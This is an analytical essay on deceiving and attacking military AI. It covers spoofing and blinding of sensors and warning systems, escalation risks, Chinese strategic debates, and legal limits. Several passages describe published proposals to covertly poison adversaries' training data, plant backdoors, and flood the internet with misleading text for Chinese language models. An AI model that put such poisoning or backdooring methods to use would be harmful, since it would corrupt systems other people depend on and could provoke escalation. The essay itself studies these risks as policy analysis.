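Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain, argues that deceiving a machine differs from deceiving a commander, starting from Sun Tzu's statement that war is based on deception. The Pentagon has counted on commercial AI as the basis for military decision aids, but companies mostly design that software without deliberate deception in mind. A marketing system would fail if customers routinely lied about what they wanted, as would a supply chain if manufacturers lied about their parts. Tangredi adds that the United States stopped worrying much about deception after the Cold War because Iraq, Serbia, Libya and the Taliban couldn't fool its sensor networks, but that China and Russia could. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, similarly argues that successful commercial AI depends on institutional conditions that war may not provide.

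The argument is strongest against commercial software that an army adopts with little change. It is weaker against AI in general, because companies have long built spam filters and fraud detectors to catch people who lie to them. Tangredi also concedes much to the opposing view by recommending investment in sensors before algorithms, on the grounds that only a sensor could establish whether the supposed tennis player ever steps onto a court.

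The opposing view is that many sensors, with software to compare their data quickly, leave little room for deception. Pikner thinks hiding a unit completely from such a system will be almost impossible by 2035. A unit that turns off its radios still gives off heat, hires civilian contractors and appears in social media posts. Under Jones's Lemma, one of the CIA maxims, deception gets harder as the victim gains channels of information. It also becomes more believable as the deceiver controls more of those channels.

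Cross-checking sensors helps identify decoys when the sensors' errors are independent, but it can create false confidence when a deceiver fools all the sensors together. Suppose 10% of contacts are real launchers and the rest are decoys, and each sensor reports a launcher for 90% of the real ones and 30% of the decoys. After one positive report, the chance that the contact is real rises to 25%. After three independent positive reports, it is 75%. If the deceiver coordinates the decoys so well that the three sensors always agree, the second and third reports add no information. The true chance is still 25%, but software that assumes independence will calculate 75%.

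More sensors may therefore make hiding harder and displaying false targets easier. *Deception In The 21st Century* notes that many American deceptions in the Pacific during the Second World War failed because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to notice them. Ryan and Singer add that the deceiver has an advantage because it can model its own forces from complete data, while the enemy works from noisy and possibly false reports. Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that technologies of misdirection were already winning.

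The war in Ukraine shows that surprise is still possible under heavy surveillance. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) recounts how, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainians hid small drones in tractor-trailers and destroyed a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. But the operation doesn't show that AI made Russia easier to deceive, since a human guard could also have missed drones inside a trailer.

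Trials with two staffs would be better evidence. Both would receive the same sensor data, but only one would have AI to interpret it, and a deception team would adapt its methods after every round. The results would support Tangredi's claim if the staff with AI fired at more decoys, especially if its errors persisted as the organisers added sensors. They would support the opposing claim if that staff wasted fewer shots and improved with each new sensor, even as the deception team learned. Combat records could provide a similar test if they showed what share of a unit's shells and missiles hit decoys before and after it adopted AI targeting.

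## Whether attacks on military AI make escalation more likely

Deceiving an enemy can turn a small clash into a larger war if the enemy makes the wrong mistake. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) distinguishes three routes to nuclear escalation. A state may escalate deliberately, inadvertently by crossing a line it didn't know its rival had drawn, or accidentally through a mistake or an unauthorised act. Attacks on military AI could contribute to all three, but inadvertent escalation is probably the biggest worry because an attacker rarely knows everything the enemy uses a system for.

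There seems to be no public case of a conflict escalating because someone fooled an AI model. The arguments on both sides therefore rest on analogies with older warning systems and on guesses about how officers behave under pressure.

### How a conflict could widen

Attackers often blind an enemy's sensors before they strike, so officers whose sensors fail have reason to expect a strike. Suppose China wants only to hide some ships leaving port, and corrupts the software that sorts American satellite pictures. The American staff notices that the software has stopped finding the ships. The staff can't tell whether China is concealing an exercise, a blockade or a missile attack on Guam, so it has to prepare for the missile attack.

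The risk of escalation grows when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. SIPRI points out that American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An attacker who blinds them to get conventional missiles through also makes it harder for the United States to see a nuclear launch. In SIPRI's example, a state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of force, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

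False targets can make the victim fire real weapons. In an exercise or a war already under way, the victim uses up some ammunition and loses its concealment, but in a tense standoff the same trick could cause the first shot. Arif (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial AI*, warns that spoofed radars and misread surveillance can cause unintended escalation. Attacks can also affect decisions further up the chain of command. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* lists data poisoning among the ways an enemy could corrupt software that advises commanders, which could lead it to recommend actions that unintentionally escalate a conflict. The attacker can't prevent such escalation by showing restraint, because the victim decides whether to fire.

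Poisoning carries a further risk because it often begins in peacetime. A defender who finds a backdoor in a quiet year can remove it and protest, but a defender who finds it during a crisis will wonder how many others exist and whether the enemy is about to use them. The defender has no way of knowing whether the intruder planted it years earlier with no particular war in mind.

An army that depends on AI may also want to strike while its AI still works. If both sides depend on it, each can expect the other to think the same way, so waiting looks risky to both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Horowitz, describes a related pressure on nuclear forces. Governments that fear losing a conventional war at machine speed may adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, or let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons.

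Attacks on AI are hard to use as a deterrent. A country can parade a missile without making it less effective, but if it demonstrates a pattern that hides tanks from an enemy's model, the enemy can retrain the model. Each side therefore has to guess what the other can do, and may start a war it would have avoided with better information. Even a secret flaw may disappear when the enemy retrains, so the attacker has a reason to exploit it early.

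This difficulty affects "mutually-assured AI malfunction", a much-discussed proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Great powers would restrain one another's pursuit of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by threatening to sabotage it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, presents the proposal as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence. For the threat to work, a rival has to believe it without learning enough to defeat it. Threatening a data centre's power supply meets that condition more easily than threatening to exploit a secret fault in a model, because the rival already knows that missiles can hit power stations.

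### What an alert means after spoofing or blinding

A warning system's value depends on how often it detects attacks, how often it gives false alarms, and how likely an attack was to begin with. If p is the prior probability of an attack, d the share of attacks detected and f the share of peaceful periods with a false alarm, then:

P(attack given an alert) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that in a certain kind of crisis, an attack is under way on 1% of days, or 100 out of 10,000. The system detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of other days. An enemy could spoof the system, raising the false alarm rate to 10%, or blind it, cutting the detection rate to 30%.

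| | True alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is real | Attacks missed | Risk of attack when the system is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 | 0.10% |
| Spoofing | 90 | 990 | 8% | 10 | 0.11% |
| Blinding | 30 | 99 | 23% | 70 | 0.71% |

Even without interference, an alert from this fairly good system has only a 48% chance of being real. Spoofing lowers that to 8%. The danger depends on whether the staff knows about the spoofing. If it doesn't, it will still treat every alert as 48% likely to be real, and will get nearly six times as many alerts. If it does know, it can discount them, but it is then more likely to dismiss a real attack, and an enemy who understands this may be tempted to launch one.

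Blinding the system makes an attack about seven times as likely when it is silent. The risk is still only 0.71%, below the 1% the staff started with, so silence from a badly damaged system should still reassure people slightly. Discovering that somebody damaged it is much more alarming. If enemies blind the system in half of all real attacks, while faults and smaller operations blind it on 5% of other days, then noticing the blinding raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 9%, before anyone considers what the system reports. An attacker with limited aims would therefore want the blinding to go unnoticed, but if the victim discovers it later, the secrecy will make those aims harder to believe.

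The best-known false alarm came in 1983, when the Soviet Oko system, which used no machine learning, reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Horowitz worries that AI could make such a decision less likely, either because governments cut the number of watch officers or because the officers come to trust the machine more than their own judgment. No large collection of real nuclear attacks exists, so engineers would have to train a warning model on simulated ones. Its measured false alarm rate might then be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a real crisis, even if nobody had tampered with it.

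### The case that such attacks are less dangerous

Some attacks on AI are reversible and kill nobody. A ship's computer disrupted by false radar contacts works normally again when the contacts stop, and engineers can replace a corrupted model with a clean copy if they have one. Interfering with a radar station's software leaves both governments more room to back down than bombing the station and its crew.

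An Atlantic Council workshop offers some support for this. Participants considered a fictional attack by a mass of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked possible responses. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes. According to the workshop's report, escalation depends more on the target, the damage and the casualties than on the use of AI in itself. But the participants were responding to an attack that used AI, not to an attack on AI. They also preferred physical strikes to cyber operations, so they apparently didn't regard hacking as a mild response. Jamming a drone and poisoning a model may therefore carry different risks of escalation, even if neither kills anyone.

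Another argument is that armies will act more slowly if they doubt their AI. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti expects distrust of targeting software to cause hesitation and force an enemy back to slower human decisions. Slower decisions would give diplomats time. Conti wants the delay for military advantage, however. He also expects misfires and overcorrections, and an attacker can't choose to cause only the hesitation.

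SIPRI treats delay as a danger in itself, because a system that fails at a crucial moment increases the chance of miscalculation. The disagreement depends largely on what sets the deadline. Losing the software may calm things down if an army was hurrying only because its software made that possible, but if a missile will arrive in 15 minutes, the loss leaves the army less time to decide.

Horowitz gives the best argument against assuming the worst, which is that leaders generally want to control escalation and officers want equipment that works. Many predictions of AI-driven nuclear war instead assume that armed forces will adopt unreliable systems and trust them completely. Fear of spoofing could itself keep armed forces from using AI for the most dangerous jobs. The United States promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to presidential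 decisions on nuclear use.

Horowitz expects the danger to change over time because people often overestimate a new technology and stop looking for errors, then may later trust it too little. By this reasoning, a spoofed warning would be most dangerous early on, while officers still trust the system. The more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. An attack on the software that guards a small or vulnerable nuclear force is therefore especially dangerous.

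### Three Chinese answers on stability

Chinese authors disagree about whether military AI makes war more likely. They mostly discuss AI weapons in general, but their arguments are also relevant to attacks on those weapons.

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, whose May 2020 PLA Daily article compared the AI arms race to a prisoner's dilemma, are the most alarmed. They imagine a fully automated battlefield on which AI locks on to everything from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins. The opponent would have less time to respond, which would increase the temptation to strike first and weaken strategic stability. They also expect cheap unmanned forces to make governments more willing to go to war, since fewer of their own soldiers would die.

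Xu and Yang add that drones, underwater craft and intelligent software in cyberspace blur the boundary between reconnaissance and attack, so an opponent may mistake their use for a direct attack. Counter-AI warfare has the same problem, because an intruder who copies a model to study its faults may leave much the same traces as one preparing to sabotage it.

Jia and Wang (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*. They argue that China and the United States already deter each other with conventional weapons, because each could destroy the bases, radars and headquarters on which the other's forces depend. AI makes these targets easier to hit but not much easier to protect, so they conclude that it will strengthen conventional deterrence and make war less likely.

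They expect AI to change little in the nuclear balance. Drones with ordinary explosives can't destroy hardened silos, and would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain caves or every missile submarine in the ocean. Better software can't help when the sensors receive no signal. A country sure of its ability to retaliate doesn't need to launch on warning, so AI needn't reduce the time it has to decide.

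Jia and Wang also mention deliberate deception as an obstacle to tracking nuclear forces with AI. They don't say so, but this implies that some attacks on AI could make nuclear war less likely. If China fills its mountains with decoy launchers that fool American software, the United States has less hope of destroying the real ones in a first strike, and China has less reason to fear one. But fooling software that warns of a nuclear attack harms stability, and the same satellite network may be used both to find launchers and to warn of attacks.

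Jia and Wang's confidence depends on the size and survival of the Chinese arsenal. They cite SIPRI's 2019 estimates of about 290 warheads for China and 6,185 for the United States. Fewer tracking successes would be enough to threaten a smaller force. Horowitz takes the tracking threat more seriously, describing how drones could follow mobile launchers and how sensors in narrow seas could detect passing submarines. Jia and Wang concede the danger of entanglement. They quote an example from Zhao Tong and Li Bin in which American underwater drones hunt Chinese attack submarines, but China fears for its missile submarines and responds forcefully. They also worry that a country losing its conventional advantage might take risks with nuclear weapons to compensate. An attack that suddenly disabled the AI of a country's conventional forces could put that country in this position.

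Liu and Li (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, think AI weakens nuclear deterrence. In *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, which is mainly about American strategy, they argue that rivals will copy that strategy, spend more and feel less safe. They write that a surprise attack by autonomous weapons might be impossible to trace, so the victim wouldn't know whom to punish, and that hard-to-trace methods would also encourage more hostile acts.

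The argument about tracing is weak for large physical attacks, since missiles and big drones have launch points and leave debris. It is stronger for data poisoning, which can look like a supplier's mistake or bad luck. A victim that can't identify the culprit may do nothing, or may blame its most obvious rival, which would be a serious problem if a third country had planted the fault. Liu and Li want China to talk to the United States to avoid an arms race or a conflict, while developing its own AI industry faster. They welcomed the two governments' April 2024 agreement to hold a first official dialogue on AI.

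### The algorithm game as war control

Some Chinese strategists would use superior AI to control escalation. Li Minghai describes an "algorithm game" in which each side tries to predict and out-plan the other. Howard Wang and John Dotson (2019), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, explain that this fits an older PLA idea called war control, which means adjusting the intensity and scope of fighting precisely enough to achieve a political aim. The Academy of Military Science set out the idea in its 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*.

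The textbook sets four limits on escalation. War must not threaten the state's survival, cause simultaneous crises at home and abroad, do fundamental damage to the economy, or prevent China from meeting its strategic development goals. Wang and Dotson find that, within those limits, PLA theory accepts considerable risk and treats controlled escalation as a useful tool.

To control a war, PLA commanders would have to direct their own forces and restrict the enemy's choices by attacking its weapons and information systems. Wang and Dotson think strategists like Li hope AI will provide the speed and foresight this requires, which people alone lack. On this reading, an attack on enemy AI could be a way to keep a war limited by taking away the enemy's options for expanding it.

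War control depends on predicting how the enemy will respond, and corrupting the enemy's software makes that response harder to predict. An enemy commander may freeze, fall back on a standing plan, or answer an attack that never happened. If the PLA then pulls ships back to signal restraint, the corrupted software may miss the withdrawal or report it as a manoeuvre. A careful planner might therefore leave some of the enemy's sensors alone so that the enemy can see when the PLA is trying to stop the fighting.

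Western analysts have called war control overconfident for reasons unrelated to AI. Wang and Dotson also caution that war control hadn't explicitly entered the PLA's operational doctrine and that, as far as they knew in 2019, Li's ideas hadn't either, so they considered both theoretical. The danger is that leaders might believe the theory of war control during a crisis, and better prediction software could make it more convincing without making it true.

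### Proposals to attack Chinese AI

American officials were publicly discussing attacks on enemy AI within weeks of Li's January 2019 article. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* reports on a special operations conference that February. Mike Kramer, who headed a technology branch in the Pentagon's organisation for countering improvised weapons, said, "We are attacking the autonomy, not just the platform." The idea was to confuse an enemy robot's algorithms by hacking, jamming and deception, without firing a shot.

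Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University told the same conference that the "AI stack" his university had designed to explain how to build AI could also show how to take it apart. AI needs planning software, which needs models, which need data and computing power, and if any layer fails, the whole system fails. Six years later, the PLA Daily printed a similar scheme for attacking data, algorithms and computing power. Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, another Pentagon body, called autonomy a possible Achilles' heel for both sides.

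The more recent proposals name China as a target. Conti wants American intelligence agencies to secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime. The surest method would be a compromised engineer inside the enemy's programme, and Conti also suggests backdoors and small distortions that accumulate slowly. Conti recognises that rivals could do the same to the United States, which relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

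Chuck de Caro, a former researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, goes further in C4ISRNET (2025). He would fill the internet with misleading text for Chinese language models to absorb, and give American weapons ambiguous names so that searches for them return useless results. He also names data centres' cooling pumps as possible targets, and mentions microwave weapons that can burn out a drone's chips from about three miles away. He argues that the developers of a technology that threatens a country's existence become strategic targets, and cites the British bombing of German rocket scientists in 1943.

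Chang Chih-wei, a reserve army colonel in Taiwan, is mostly concerned with survival. Chang's June 2026 article in the navy's journal describes "Prophet", a Chinese wargaming system that can estimate where hidden units are from incomplete data and past behaviour. Hiding and keeping radio silence might no longer protect ships from such software. Chang therefore wants equipment that produces false heat, sound and radio signatures consistent enough to mislead the software, and camouflage that changes with its surroundings.

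An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia can't win an AI race against China or the United States and should specialise in defeating AI instead. It proposes "data deserts", where jamming, false signals and silence leave enemy models with nothing useful to analyse, and "inverse logic", or behaving in ways a model wouldn't expect. The essay contrasts a defensive Western approach with an offensive Chinese and Russian one, which it warns risks uncontrolled escalation. Conti and de Caro's proposals don't fit that division well.

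These ideas differ a good deal in how they might widen a conflict.

| Proposal | When it would begin | How it might escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Chang: false signatures and changing camouflage | Mostly in wartime | Draws real fire, perhaps near civilians |
| The Forge: data deserts | Partly in peacetime | Sudden jamming and silence look like preparation for an attack |
| Conti: covert poisoning | In peacetime | China finds the fault during a crisis, or the model misfires |
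| De Caro: physical attacks on hardware and developers | Possibly before a war | People die, and China may retaliate in kind |

Chang's proposal is probably the safest, since Taiwan would be altering its own ships and signals without entering anyone's network. De Caro's would be the hardest to pass off as harmless interference. None of these articles is government policy, and neither is a signed essay in the PLA Daily. Conti says the views are the author's own, and de Caro's article is an opinion column.

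### Arms race or parallel discovery

Judging by the dates, the idea probably arose independently in China and the United States. Li's article was about out-planning the enemy, so the officials at the American conference can't have taken the idea of tampering with algorithms from it. They cited civilian research, including an experiment in which bits of tape made software misread a stop sign. Chinese authors could read the same papers, and some were studying American defence research by 2020. An officer in either country who learned that tape could fool a car would soon think of applying the same method to tanks.

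In an arms race, each side does more because the other is doing more. The published arguments now partly fit this pattern. Conti justifies poisoning partly by the threat of Chinese and Russian poisoning, Chang responds to particular PLA systems, and Liu and Li expect American military AI to provoke imitation. But authors often cite a foreign threat to win support for something they already wanted, so a budget or programme that changed soon after news of a rival's would be better evidence. The public record contains no clear example of such a change for attacks on AI. DARPA's SABER programme tests American systems, and Probasco and colleagues describe no PLA purchase request for tools to attack an enemy's models.

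Parallel discovery therefore explains the record to date better than an arms race does, although a race may be starting. In a race, one country's restraint might slow the other down, but restraint will do much less if both are applying public research, because the other country can still read published work such as the stop sign experiment.

### What law and diplomacy restrict

It isn't yet clear in international law when fooling a machine counts as an attack. William Boothby, a retired deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal service, argues in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that a state isn't using force under the UN Charter if it takes non-forceful steps to stop another state from using AI-enabled weapons against it, provided that third countries suffer no harm. Camouflage would presumably qualify, but deflecting a missile into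 a neighbouring country is much harder to judge.

Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Boothby thinks a state that takes full control of an enemy missile and kills people with it has probably become the attacker. If it knocks the missile off course without choosing a new target, the side that fired remains responsible for the violence. Many attacks on AI fall between those cases. A backdoor that makes a drone ignore tanks doesn't direct it to a new target, but the drone may then attack something else.

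Whether tricking an AI counts as an attack determines whether the side that uses the AI or the side that tricks it must take precautions to protect civilians. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik proposes to decide this by foreseeable harm. The title refers to backdoors that an ordinary object, such as a pair of sunglasses, can trigger. Under this test, soldiers who put on sunglasses so that a drone ignores them probably aren't attacking anyone, but engineers probably are if they could foresee that their trigger would send the drone towards a hospital.

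Kwik adds in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* that few people have examined how attacks that fool AI fit the rules on perfidy, which forbid killing or capturing enemies by falsely claiming legal protection. The question bears on the work of the Chinese rocket engineers who made a classifier label howitzers as civilian cars. A human gunner could still recognize a howitzer, and hiding equipment is legal. But if an army learns that its software mistakes guns for cars, it may stop trusting the label "car", which would put real motorists in greater danger.

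Peacetime poisoning has fewer legal limits because the law of armed conflict doesn't yet apply. In the United States, covert action requires a written decision by the president and notice to Congress. Conti would also follow the wartime principles as policy, targeting only military models and using triggers that work only in defined military situations. These restrictions would reduce the risk to civilians, but they wouldn't help a Chinese officer who found the backdoor understand its purpose.

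Diplomats have mostly dealt with how states use their own AI, as in the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear weapons. Sixty countries have endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military AI. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the United States hasn't rescinded the declaration, but its current AI policy doesn't address nuclear command. These commitments may stop a spoofed machine from launching a missile by itself, but they don't forbid spoofing it or help a president who believes a false warning.

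Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters. Governments would share information about where they deploy systems that use machine learning. The agreement could help after a drone fires at a decoy or strays across a border, because both sides have an interest in explaining an accident. It would help less with poisoning, since a government that has secretly corrupted a rival's model is unlikely to admit it, even to calm a crisis.

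A promise to leave nuclear warning systems alone would address the worst case more directly. But neither side could prove that it had hidden nothing in the other's models, and the promise would also have to cover the satellites that warn of conventional missiles, which are among the targets an attacker would most want to blind.
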